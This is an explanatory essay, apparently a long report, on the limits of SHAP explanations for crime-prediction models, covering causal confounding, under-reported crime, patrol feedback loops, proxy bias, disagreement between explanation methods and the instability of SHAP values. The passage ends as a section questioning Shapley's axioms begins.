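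*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes another way explanations can mislead. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood sugar, so a high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes if the patient ate a lot. Ordinary Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look as if it protects against diabetes. This is collider bias, a false association between two causes that appears when an analyst takes their shared effect into account.

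Crime data could produce the same bias. Suppose a model predicts burglaries from the number of emergency calls and the number of residents who have a crime-reporting app. On a street with many app users, the same number of calls means fewer burglaries. A large number of app users could therefore get a negative SHAP value, which would make the app appear to prevent burglary. Martin and Haufe's method would remove this bias if the causal graph were right.

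None of these methods would correct the original theft example. Asymmetric values, causal Shapley values and Causal SHAP values all add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, so the venue, as the only feature, still gets +0.8. The cc-Shapley value is also +0.8, because streets with a venue have 0.8 more thefts than average. Even if busyness were in the data and the graph were correct, cc-Shapley would give a venue on a busy street +0.4, because it observes the scored feature instead of changing it. In the diabetes example, blood sugar gets a high value for the same reason, though it is a result of the disease.

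### Why the causal graph is the hard part

Data alone are often not enough to determine the graph. Suppose someone measures how busy the streets in the theft example are and finds that 90% of streets with a venue are busy, compared with 10% of the others. If the venues came first and drew the crowds, closing a venue would prevent an average of 1.6 thefts a month. But the crowds may have come first and attracted the venues, in which case closing one would prevent none. Both explanations produce the same table, so no method that uses only the table can tell them apart.

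*Causal Shapley Values* makes the same point with four causal graphs that fit the same data on two features: the first feature causes the second, the second causes the first, each affects the other, or a hidden common cause affects both. These graphs lead to different explanations of the same prediction, and the analyst has to use outside knowledge to choose between them.

The order of cause and effect is sometimes easy to establish. For example, burglaries in April cannot have caused street lamps to fail in March. But a model with 30 features has 435 pairs of features, and the order is hard to establish for many of them. Shops bring people to a street, people may attract thieves, and theft may drive away both people and shops. Data from many months could help, but the effects may take anything from days to years to appear.

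Frye and colleagues designed their method so that an analyst who knows only some of the causal relationships can still use it. But software can't supply that knowledge. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, calculates both asymmetric and causal Shapley values, but the user has to specify the causal order and, for causal values, which groups of features share a hidden cause. If two analysts disagree about whether bars attract crowds or crowds attract bars, they will get different values from the same model.

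### Estimating one effect directly

An official who is considering one measure, such as closing venues, does not need to divide a prediction among 30 features. It may be better to estimate the effect of that one measure. Double machine learning is a method for doing so that can still use boosted trees. Dillon and colleagues describe three steps, which here would be:

1. Train a model to predict which streets have a venue from the possible confounders, such as busyness.
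2. Train another model to predict thefts from the same confounders.
3. Subtract both sets of predictions from the actual figures, and check whether streets with more venues than expected also have more thefts than expected.

In the theft example, busyness predicts every street's thefts exactly, which leaves no variation for the venues to explain, so the method correctly estimates their effect as zero. Without data on busyness, the method just compares streets with and without a venue, and wrongly estimates that each venue causes 1.6 thefts.

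The same thing happened in the subscription data. The company had measured all the confounders for advertising, and the method correctly found no evidence of an effect. For discounts, the company had not measured customers' need for the product, and the method estimated a large negative effect although the true effect was positive.

The analyst also has to leave out anything that the measure affects. Including the March burglaries would hide the lamps' effect on April's burglaries. Some variation in the measure must remain after the first step. In the camera example none does, because past robberies predict exactly which streets have cameras. When it is unclear whether to include a feature, Dillon and colleagues generally consider it safer to include it, because leaving out a confounder can make an effect appear where there is none.

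Shapley's formula can help with this question if it is applied to confounding instead of a prediction. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses it to show how much each measured feature contributes to the confounding of an estimated effect. A feature can strongly predict which streets get cameras without being a confounder, because a confounder also has to affect crime.

### Experiments that changed real places

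A randomised experiment accounts for confounders that nobody has measured. Suppose the council in the theft example closes 250 of the 500 venues, chosen at random. In both groups, about 90% of the streets will be busy, so both will average about 1.8 thefts, and the council will learn that closing venues prevents nothing. It doesn't need to know how busy the streets are, or even to have thought of busyness as a cause.

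*Effect of Remediating Blighted Vacant Land on Shootings* (2019) describes an experiment of this kind in Philadelphia. Researchers randomly selected 541 vacant lots and grouped them into 110 clusters of neighbouring lots. They randomly assigned each cluster to greening, a cheaper programme of mowing and removing rubbish, or no treatment. The trial ran from spring 2013 to March 2015.

Branas, South and colleagues (2018) found in *Citywide cluster randomized trial to restore blighted vacant land* that treating vacant lots in neighbourhoods below the poverty line reduced overall crime by 13.3%. Gun violence fell by 29.1%, burglary by 21.9% and nuisance offences by 30.3%. These figures are for poorer neighbourhoods in one city, so the effects could differ elsewhere.

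Aaron Chalfin and colleagues tested street lighting in New York. The study covered about 80 public housing developments, and roughly half of them, chosen at random, had temporary light towers from March to August 2016. After allowing for effects on nearby areas, they estimated that the lights reduced serious outdoor crime at night by at least 36%.

SHAP values could give a different impression of either measure. If a city usually improves the lighting where crime is high, lights could have positive SHAP values even though they prevent crime. Vacant lots could have values near zero in a model that includes last year's shootings. Neither result would contradict the experiments, which measured what happened when someone changed a place, because SHAP only divides a prediction among the model's features.

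The experiments also give more specific guidance. A policy reader can't use a SHAP value for the number of vacant lots to choose between planting grass on them, building on them and fencing them. The Philadelphia trial compared two treatments that a city could pay for.

Councils cannot run experiments on every feature, because they cannot randomly assign poverty or population to neighbourhoods. Dillon and colleagues list alternatives that use nearly random variation. For example, if a city installs cameras district by district, researchers can compare the change in crime in districts that have them with the change in districts still waiting. If the city installs cameras only on streets with more than 20 robberies a year, researchers can compare streets just above and just below that cutoff.

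### Using SHAP to choose what to test

The strongest case for SHAP in this area is that it can help researchers decide what to test, since they cannot afford to test everything. Despite their critical results, Wang and colleagues accept that researchers can use explanations to generate hypotheses, as long as they use more rigorous methods for confirmation. SHAP's good average performance in Wang and colleagues' tests somewhat supports this use, since a list of hypotheses can be useful even if some are wrong.

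*Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (2026), a study of internet access by census tract, describes SHAP as a way to screen factors for policy and states that their importance is predictive, not causal. It also argues that Shapley's mathematical guarantees make SHAP faithful enough for this purpose, but those guarantees concern how SHAP divides up the prediction and don't make the top-ranked factor any more likely to be a cause.

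A crime analyst could improve the list by removing features that no one can change and features that crime may have caused. The analyst could then ask people who know the area what else might explain the pattern for each remaining feature. In the theft example, a local officer would probably mention the crowds.

However, the list should not come from SHAP alone. Testing a feature that turns out not to affect crime wastes the time and money of one trial, but a real cause left off the list may never be tested. In the lamp example, an analyst who tested only the features with large SHAP values would never test the lamps.

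## Can SHAP values show whether a crime model is biased?

The examples with venues, lamps and cameras assumed that police know about every crime. In fact they know about only some crimes, and that share varies from place to place. SHAP values explain predictions of recorded crime, so they cannot show whether the records represent offending fairly.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

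Suppose two districts, Northside and Southside, have equal populations and 10 offences a month each. Police record 8 in Northside and 4 in Southside, perhaps because Northside's residents report more offences or officers patrol there more. A model whose only feature is the district predicts 8 for Northside and 4 for Southside. The baseline is 6, so the SHAP value of the district is +2 in Northside and −2 in Southside.

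These values describe the model correctly, but someone who took them to describe offending would wrongly conclude that Northside has more crime. Testing the model on later months would not expose the mistake, because if police go on recording 8 and 4, the predictions will match the records exactly.

Using more features would not expose the bias either. If the model used past recorded crime and the distance to a police station instead of the district, SHAP would divide the +2 between them. The chart would then seem to explain why Northside has more crime.

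### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records with a separate estimate of drug use in Oakland, California. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national health survey with an artificial population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use was spread fairly evenly, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

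Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a vendor of crime prediction software, on the city's drug records for each day of 2011. The algorithm, which is not a tree model, uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. It assumes that each crime makes others nearby more likely, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. Police following it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. They concluded that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

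The study used real arrests but simulated patrols. The estimate of offending also assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum states in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). If people use drugs all over the city but sell them mainly in a few places, part of the difference between the two maps could be real.

### Crimes that victims do not report

PredPol has said it uses neither arrests nor drug offences. Most other crime records start with a report from the public. Victims and witnesses make around 80% of crime reports and police on the scene make about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

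Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether these reports could also mislead a model. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, where between 13% and 33% of victims had reported the crime, depending on the district. They simulated six years of crime at the rates in the survey, deleted the unreported crimes and fitted a model similar to PredPol's to the reported ones. Each day, the model picked the 50 cells, each a kilometre wide, where it predicted the most crime.

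In Usaquén, which had the lowest reporting rate (13%) and the highest share of victims, the model picked only 20.4% of the true number of hot spots on average. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it picked 126.1%. A cell in another low-reporting district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. When the researchers fitted the same model to all the simulated crimes, it picked about the right number in every district. The simulation included no patrols, so differences in reporting alone caused the errors.

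Poor or minority areas do not always report a smaller share of crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25–33% for other racial pairs. Research reviewed in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) found that people report more when they see the police as just and legitimate, a perception that is hard to measure street by street.

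Even people who know the reporting rates may ignore them. *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (González, De Martini and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 182 Colombian police captains. Each captain saw the number of reports and the reporting rate in two fictitious neighbourhoods, and was paid for correctly guessing which had more crime. For example, 120 reports at a reporting rate of 75% mean 160 crimes, while 100 reports at 50% mean 200. The captains were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, but only 41% of the time when it did not. Readers of a SHAP chart have less information than the captains had, because the chart doesn't include reporting rates.

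### When patrols change the data

Predictions can also affect the records that later models learn from. If officers go where a model predicts crime, they may discover more offences, and the next model will then predict even more crime there. Lum and Isaac simulated this by adding 20% to the recorded crimes wherever PredPol's algorithm would have sent officers. The algorithm's predictions became increasingly concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

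Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that this can happen in a simple mathematical model. Each day, an officer chooses which of two areas to visit by drawing a ball from an urn that holds one colour for each area. The officer puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour if the visit uncovers a crime. Suppose visits uncover a crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% in the second. If visits were proportional to crime, the second area would get 52.4% of them, but in this model its share approaches 100% in the long run.

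Reports from residents weaken this loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. If the reports are accurate and count as much as the officer's discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second area 53.6% of the visits, which is almost right. The error is larger when the areas differ more. With crime rates of 10% and 30%, the second area would get 82% of the visits instead of 75%.

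Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction. If officers spend 90% of their time in one of the two areas, the software should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there. In simulations based on the Oakland data, this brought the predictions close to the true rates. But the simulations assumed that discoveries and reports both follow the true crime rates, and the Bogotá survey shows that reports may not.

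A newer simulation suggests that the direction of the bias is hard to guess. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol's algorithm with two kinds of hotspot map over 300 simulated days. They ran eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crimes. Of the three methods, PredPol's algorithm divided officers most evenly between Black and white neighbourhoods in five scenarios. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew under PredPol's algorithm in all eight, more often than under either map. Its patrols shifted over time towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards white ones when it used records of all crimes.

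Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that had happened and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate. Their simulation therefore could not produce the kind of error found in Bogotá.

Less evidence comes from real patrols. PredPol's founders studied Los Angeles and reported that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts had chosen the hot spots, according to The Markup (2021). This is a reason to doubt that the software made arrests more unequal than they already were. It does not show that either set of hot spots matched where crime happened, and Semsar and colleagues point out that the study did not examine long-term feedback.

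None of these studies used SHAP, but their results affect how to interpret SHAP values. In a model trained on such records, past recorded crime could have a large positive SHAP value in a heavily patrolled area. The value would not show how much of that crime was recorded only because officers were there to see it.

### Leaving race out of the model

A police force may try to prevent bias by leaving race out of its model. Race then has no SHAP value, but housing, past arrests and location can act as proxies for it, carrying much of the same information.

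Suppose that 90% of Northside's residents are Black and 90% of Southside's are not. The model still uses only the district, and predicts 8 crimes for Northside and 4 for Southside. Black residents then live in districts with an average of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6 predicted crimes, compared with 4.4 for other residents. A SHAP chart of this model would list only the district.

*Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) measured a similar effect in a model that used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When the model used sex, the gap between its predictions for men and women was 0.193 (the largest possible gap is 1). In a version whose output did not depend on sex, the contribution of sex was zero, but the gap was still 0.184. The gap now came from marital status and family relationship, which has categories such as "husband" and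 "wife".

An auditor can look for proxies by training a second model to predict race from the crime model's features. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that the features carry little information about race. If the AUC is high, SHAP values for the second model can help identify which features carry the most. This check requires data on race, which the police force may not have collected.

### Dividing a gap between two groups

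SHAP is most useful for an audit after someone has found that a model's scores differ between groups. A group's average SHAP values add up to the difference between its average score and the baseline. Subtracting one group's average for each feature from the other group's therefore shows how much that feature contributes to the gap in scores. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* describes this method.

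Suppose a model predicts reoffending for two groups of equal size. The average predicted risk is 40% in group A and 30% in group B, so the baseline is 35%. The average SHAP values, in percentage points, are:

| Feature | Group A | Group B | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | +4 | −4 | 8 |
| Employment | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| Age | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Total | +5 | −5 | 10 |

Past arrests account for 8 of the 10 points. Age narrows the gap, perhaps because group A is older on average and the model gives older people lower scores. An auditor with limited time therefore has reason to examine the arrest data first. But removing past arrests from the model might not close the gap by 8 points, because the model could rely on other features instead, as the income model did.

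The table cannot show whether the gap is unjust. Suppose people in group A average four past arrests and people in group B average two. In one city, group A committed an average of eight offences per person and group B four, and police made an arrest for half of each group's offences. In another city, both groups committed an average of eight offences per person, but police made an arrest for half of group A's offences and a quarter of group B's. The arrest records could be identical in the two cities, and the same model would then produce the same scores and the same table. Even in the first city, whether police should use past arrests in this way is a question of policy and law.

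The division also does not reflect how the features affect one another, as *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) points out. If arrests cause people to lose their jobs, some of the 4 points for employment result from arrests.

A gap of zero can be misleading too. Suppose half of group A has a predicted risk of 10% and the other half 50%, while everyone in group B has 30%. Both groups average 30%, but if officers visit everyone with a risk above 40%, they will visit half of group A and nobody in group B. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) states more generally that equal averages for every feature are neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity, the standard under which both groups have the same distribution of scores. Begley and colleagues give an example of why they are not necessary. They adjusted the income model until the gap between men and women almost disappeared, but several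 features still made large contributions that cancelled each other out.

A developer can also build a model that makes much the same predictions as a biased one but looks harmless in explanations like SHAP values, so an auditor should always compare the groups' scores directly too.

### Which audits need other evidence

To find out whether a model makes more mistakes about one group, an auditor needs to compare its predictions with what happened to the people or places it scored. Comparing average scores is not enough. Ingram and colleagues checked the errors of their models of reoffending among people on parole in Georgia. Among people with no recorded reoffending, their XGBoost model wrongly predicted it 1.30 times as often for Black people as for white people, outside the range of 0.80 to 1.25 that the researchers treated as acceptable. Among people who did reoffend, the model failed to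 predict it about twice as often for women as for men. The paper's SHAP charts show neither disparity because they combine everyone in one plot.

Error rates still depend on the records. In the Northside and Southside example, the predictions match the records exactly, so the error is zero in both districts. In Georgia, if the model predicted that someone would reoffend and they did so without getting caught, the prediction would count as a false alarm. The true ratios could therefore be higher or lower than those in the audit.

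A victim survey could expose the problem by showing that police record 80% of offences in Northside and 40% in Southside. Dividing the recorded crimes by these rates gives 10 offences in each district. Akpinar and colleagues tried this correction in their simulation. It brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the true figure, but did not reliably pick the right cells. Correcting individual cells would require separate surveys of hundreds of small areas.

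Even district figures can be imprecise. If the 10,000 people in the Bogotá survey were spread evenly over its 19 districts, each district would have about 530 respondents and perhaps 70 victims. An estimated reporting rate of 28% could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points in either direction. Without a local survey, an auditor can look for places whose records differ from those of similar places. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes a method for this, but states that an unusual pattern does not measure missing crime.

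To check for feedback, an auditor needs to know where officers patrolled and whether an officer or a member of the public first reported each crime. One test is to retrain the model using only crimes that the public reported. If the new predictions are lower than the original ones mainly in heavily patrolled areas, crimes discovered by officers were probably raising the original predictions there.

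| Question for the audit | What SHAP can contribute | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a particular feature? | How much the feature contributes to the scores | Direct tests of the model, and a check for proxies |
| Why do average scores differ between groups? | Each feature's share of the gap | The group each person or area belongs to |
| Does the model make more mistakes about one group? | Features to examine once someone finds a difference | Outcomes, and error rates for each group |
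| Do the records match actual offending? | Nothing | Victim surveys, or health surveys for drug use |
| Do patrols feed back into the data? | Nothing on its own | Patrol records and the source of each crime report |

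## How much do the explanations change with the method, the model or the data?

Most SHAP studies of crime explain one model with one method, so a reader cannot tell whether another reasonable model or method would have produced a different chart. Khalfa, Theinert and Hardyns instead explained the same burglary model in several ways and compared the results in their Ghent study, *Comparing XAI techniques for interpreting short-term burglary predictions at micro-places*.

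They divided the city into cells 200 metres wide and left out those with little or no housing. They then trained an XGBoost model with 76 features on data from 2014 to 2017 to predict which of the remaining 1,859 cells would have a burglary in a given week. In the test year, 2018, the average weekly AUC was 0.78.

### One burglary model, several explanations

The researchers ranked the features by gain, permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP value. Gain measures how much the tests on a feature reduced the model's errors during training. Permutation importance measures how far the AUC falls on the test data when someone shuffles a feature's values between cases.

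| Measure | Highest-ranked features |
|---|---|
| Gain | Ethnic diversity, street connectivity |
| Permutation importance | Transport infrastructure, residential land, street connectivity |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | Street connectivity, transport infrastructure, residential land |

These four features and the one-year burglary trend were near the top of all three rankings, though in a different order each time.

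Khalfa and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME explanations of four predictions from one week, two of high risk and two of low risk, with one right and one wrong in each pair. For both high-risk cells, street connectivity and ethnic diversity raised the prediction according to both methods. SHAP also attributed part of the increase to recent burglaries, while LIME attributed part to the long-term trend but none to recent burglaries. Humidity lowered the prediction according to SHAP but not LIME. Someone who saw the SHAP chart might therefore focus on preventing repeat burglaries in the next few weeks, while someone who saw the LIME chart might prefer long-term measures.

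The researchers conclude that SHAP and LIME often diverge on individual places, but they describe the differences without quantifying them. The test year had about 97,000 cell-weeks, so four predictions can show that the methods sometimes disagree, but not how often.

### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME replaces the complex model with a simple one that is only meant to work near the case in question:

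1. It makes many variations of the case by randomly changing its features.
2. It runs the original model on each variation.
3. It gives more weight to variations that are closer to the case.
4. It fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the predictions.
5. It reports the simple model's coefficients as the explanation.

LIME fits a simple model g by minimising Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², usually with a penalty for using many features. Here f is the original model, z is a variation and π(z) is its weight.

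The model predicted 9 crimes a year for the cell with a recent burglary and a late-night venue. To explain this prediction, LIME could generate all four combinations of the two features equally often, with a weight of 1 for the cell as it is, 0.5 for each version with one feature changed and 0.25 for the version with both changed. The best-fitting linear model would then have a coefficient of 5.7 for the burglary and 3.7 for the venue, compared with interventional SHAP values of 2.7 and 1.7.

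Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Removing the burglary lowers the prediction by 7 if the cell has a venue and by 3 if it does not, and LIME's 5.7 is a weighted average of those two drops. SHAP's 2.7 is the burglary's share of the gap between this cell's prediction and the city's average. Unlike LIME's coefficients, the SHAP values must add up to that gap.

SHAP and LIME can give opposite signs for the same feature. In the earlier street-light example, each light lowered the prediction by 0.5, and a cell with few lights had a SHAP value of +3. LIME's coefficient would be −0.5, because it measures how the prediction changes with each added light. If LIME first sorted the numbers of lights into ranges, as it often does, the coefficient would instead measure the effect of being in the lowest range, which is positive.

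LIME's results also depend on how far its variations are from the case being explained. Suppose a model predicts 6 crimes for cells with three or more past burglaries and 2 for all others. For a cell with nine, LIME will show no effect of past burglaries if its variations all have between seven and eleven, but a positive effect if they range from zero to eighteen. SHAP compares the cell with the whole city, so it will give past burglaries a positive value.

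An analyst can remove some of these differences by using the same ranges and comparisons for both methods. Differences caused by feature interactions are harder to remove. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) explains that LIME and SHAP give similar results for a model that only adds up separate contributions, but may differ when features interact. *GRANITE* (2026) adds that methods also differ because they treat correlated features differently.

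LIME also has random error, because each run uses different variations of the same case. In an experiment with a fixed model, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

### How often methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) has the best-known measurements of how much explanation methods disagree. The researchers first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees looked at whether the methods had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, and almost none expected the numbers to match.

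Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into scores. Suppose one method's top three features are, in order, past burglaries, bars and income, and another's are bars, past burglaries and lighting. The lists share two features out of three, so the feature agreement is 0.67. No feature has the same position in both, so the rank agreement is zero.

They then compared six methods on several datasets, including records of 4,937 defendants with risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. In those cases, features that ranked high under one method tended to rank low under the other. But four of the six methods do not work on decision trees, so the relevant comparison for boosted trees is between LIME and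 KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model.

The researchers also asked data scientists how they deal with such conflicts. In 86% of the answers, respondents either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Newer comparisons of LIME and SHAP have also found partial agreement. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, the two methods' global rankings shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP.

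Usually nobody can say which feature ranking is right, but a model simple enough to have exact feature importances gives a correct ranking to compare against. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested LIME and KernelSHAP on such a model of heart disease. LIME identified about six of the model's ten most important features, and using more cases did not help. KernelSHAP's ranking kept getting closer to the correct one with more cases. This test may favour SHAP, because the exact importances of such models are usually averages of feature contributions, which resemble mean absolute SHAP values.

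Sarpong and Commey consider it "usually ill-posed" to ask which method is correct for most models, because the methods calculate different things. When methods do agree, *XALIGN* (2026) treats the agreement as evidence that a result does not come from the quirks of one method, though not as proof that the model has learned a true relationship. Even perfect agreement would apply only to the model being explained, and another model might use different features.

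### Equally accurate models that use different features

Many models can predict the same data almost equally well. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) calls the group of models with close to the best accuracy a Rashomon set. It proposes reporting the least and the most that any model in the set relies on a feature.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) applies this idea to logistic regressions that predict whether defendants will reoffend within two years. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature does not increase the model's error, and 1.05 means that the error rises by 5%. Among the good models, reliance on age ranged from 1 to about 1.05, so two researchers with almost equally accurate models could disagree about whether age helps to predict reoffending. Reliance on criminal history went up to about 1.13, and almost all the good models relied on it. The models that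 relied most on criminal history relied less on race.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how the choice of model affects SHAP values. The study trained five models on each of 24 datasets, using XGBoost, two other boosted-tree programs, a random forest and logistic regression. It then compared the models' SHAP rankings for cases in which all five made the same yes-or-no prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, and in 39.7% of those on the COMPAS data. Among defendants whom both XGBoost and logistic regression rated as high-risk, prior convictions ranked first for XGBoost and age ranked first for logistic regression.

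These figures may overstate how much equivalent models disagree, because two models can make the same yes-or-no prediction with probabilities of 51% and 99%. Thackshanaramana also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so some of the disagreement could come from the calculation method. The best comparison is between the three boosted-tree programs, which had average accuracies of 82.3% to 82.7%. The correlations between their SHAP rankings still averaged only 0.71 to 0.73.

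An analyst can estimate how much each case's explanation depends on the choice of model by training several models and averaging the correlations between their SHAP rankings for that case. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with only 34% when the average was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana calls this score a heuristic without statistical guarantees, but a police analyst could use it to flag cells where the dependence is strong.

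### Why retraining changes the values

Retraining can change the feature attributions even if the analyst always uses XGBoost and SHAP. To find out why, the analyst has to change one thing at a time.

The random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training. It matters if XGBoost builds each tree from a random sample of cases or features. Many analysts use this sampling to reduce overfitting, but XGBoost doesn't do it by default, which is probably why Thackshanaramana got identical rankings from XGBoost models with different seeds.

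The choice of reference cases can change SHAP explanations more than the training seed does. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested several types of model, including XGBoost. They first changed the training seed while keeping the explanation settings fixed, then kept the model and changed the 100 reference cases. Retraining generally made more difference on datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases, but the reference sample made more difference on datasets of about 45,000. This is probably because more training data makes the model more stable, while 100 reference cases remain a small sample. The top feature sometimes changed even for predictions made with very high confidence.

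Correlated features make boosted trees particularly unstable. Suppose bars and bus stops are on almost the same streets. The first tree has to test one of them, and the choice may depend on a few thefts. If it tests bars, it corrects only part of the errors, and the remaining errors still fit bars slightly better than bus stops, so later trees tend to test bars too. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports a simulation with five correlated, equally important features. As a single model gained trees, one feature got a growing share of the credit.

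Caraker and colleagues found that averaging the SHAP values of separately trained models made feature rankings much more consistent between repeated runs on a breast cancer dataset. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, rankings from the usual single model scored 0.376, and rankings from an average over up to 30 deliberately varied models scored 0.925. Averaging models retrained with new seeds gave about 0.86. But an average over many models does not explain the one model that a police force uses, which may depend on bars and ignore bus stops.

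Khalfa and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for other periods or map grids. An analyst could test whether the period matters by training one model on 2014–15 and another on 2016–17, then comparing their SHAP values for the same cells. Each model would have only half the data, so some differences would arise by chance. Training a model on each of two random halves of the neighbourhoods would give a rough idea of how large these chance differences are.

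The map grid can change what a feature means. If thefts happen 60 metres from a bar, a grid of 50-metre cells will almost always separate them, while a 200-metre grid will usually put them in the same cell. If the model counts only the bars within each cell, SHAP might attribute some of the predicted thefts to the bar on the 200-metre grid but none on the 50-metre grid. *Comparing machine learning-based crime predictions across micro-geographic units* (2025) found no substantial difference in XGBoost's performance between rectangular and hexagonal cells, and only a marginally higher hit rate for street segments than for 50-metre cells. It compared accuracy and did not use SHAP, so the explanations could still differ.

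### Exact values for an uncertain model

Goldwasser and Hooker (2023) point out in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* that the sampling in KernelSHAP can change even the order of the features from one run to the next. TreeSHAP has no such sampling error, but getting the same values on every run can make them look more certain than they are, since a slightly different set of crimes would have produced a different model.

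The problem is worst when a model is overfitted, meaning that it has learned random variation in its training data. Suppose 1,000 cells all have the same 5% risk of burglary, and 50 of them have a burglary this month by chance. A model with enough deep trees can single out those 50 cells using tests such as whether the nearest postbox is between 212 and 218 metres away, and it may predict a risk of almost 100% for them. TreeSHAP will then correctly show that the distance to a postbox raised some predictions by tens of percentage points, even though that distance doesn't help predict where burglaries will happen next month.

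When a model is much more accurate on its training data than on its test data, as the London theft model is, some of its SHAP values may partly reflect noise.

Calculating SHAP values on the test data does not remove the noise, because the calculation uses the model's predictions, not whether a crime occurred. Permutation importance does use the actual outcomes. If postbox distance has a high mean absolute SHAP value but shuffling it does not lower the AUC on the test data, the model has probably learned noise, though a correlated feature may instead contain the same information. Shuffling correlated features together can test for this.

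### Putting ranges on SHAP values

Researchers can estimate how much SHAP values depend on the particular crimes in the data by retraining the model many times on resampled data. They usually resample by drawing cases at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. With crime data, drawing single cell-months would make the ranges of SHAP values too narrow, because neighbouring cells and consecutive months resemble each other.

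The Ghent data contain 483,430 cell-weeks after the exclusions, but a street layout hardly changes from week to week, so for street connectivity the data cover at most 1,859 separate places. Ethnic diversity has even fewer separate values, because the researchers derived it from figures for whole neighbourhoods.

The solution is to resample whole blocks:

1. Calculate all the features, including past crime counts, from the original data.
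2. Divide the city into groups of neighbouring cells and the period into runs of consecutive months. Each combination is a block.
3. Draw as many blocks as there were originally, with replacement.
4. Retrain the model, including any step that chooses its settings.
5. Calculate SHAP values for the same cells each time, with the same value function and reference set.
6. Repeat this perhaps 200 times and report the range that contains the middle 90% of each feature's values.

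For features that barely change over time, it is safer to make each block a group of cells kept together for the whole period. The blocks should be large enough that cells and months in different blocks are mostly unrelated, but five or six blocks are too few to give reliable ranges.

In an invented example, five retrained models give these SHAP values, in percentage points, for the same street:

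| Retrained model | Bars | Bus stops | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The value for bars ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 across the models, so a researcher should not claim that bars matter more than bus stops. The total for bars and bus stops stays between 3.8 and 4.2. To find this range, the researcher has to add the two values within each model. Adding the ends of the separate ranges would make the total appear to range from 0.9 to 7.1.

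Whether a reader needs such a range depends on the question. A resident who asks why the software flagged a street last night needs only the SHAP values from the model the police used. The range matters when a researcher uses SHAP values to say what is associated with burglary in the city, because it shows how much that finding might change with different data.

The ranges don't account for errors that all the resamples share, such as under-recorded crime in one district, so they could be narrow but centered on the wrong values.

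## Is SHAP trustworthy enough for policing, or should the model itself be simple?

Retraining and resampling can show how stable a SHAP value is, but a stable value can still be the wrong explanation. The main reason to think that SHAP gives the right one is Shapley's proof, which supports an argument in three steps:

1. A division of a prediction among its features should satisfy Shapley's axioms.
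2. Only one division satisfies them.
3. That division is therefore the right explanation.

Critics have objected to every step of explaining predictions with SHAP. Some conclude that analysts should stop using it for important decisions, and others that police should use models simple enough to understand without it.

### Are the axioms reasonable?

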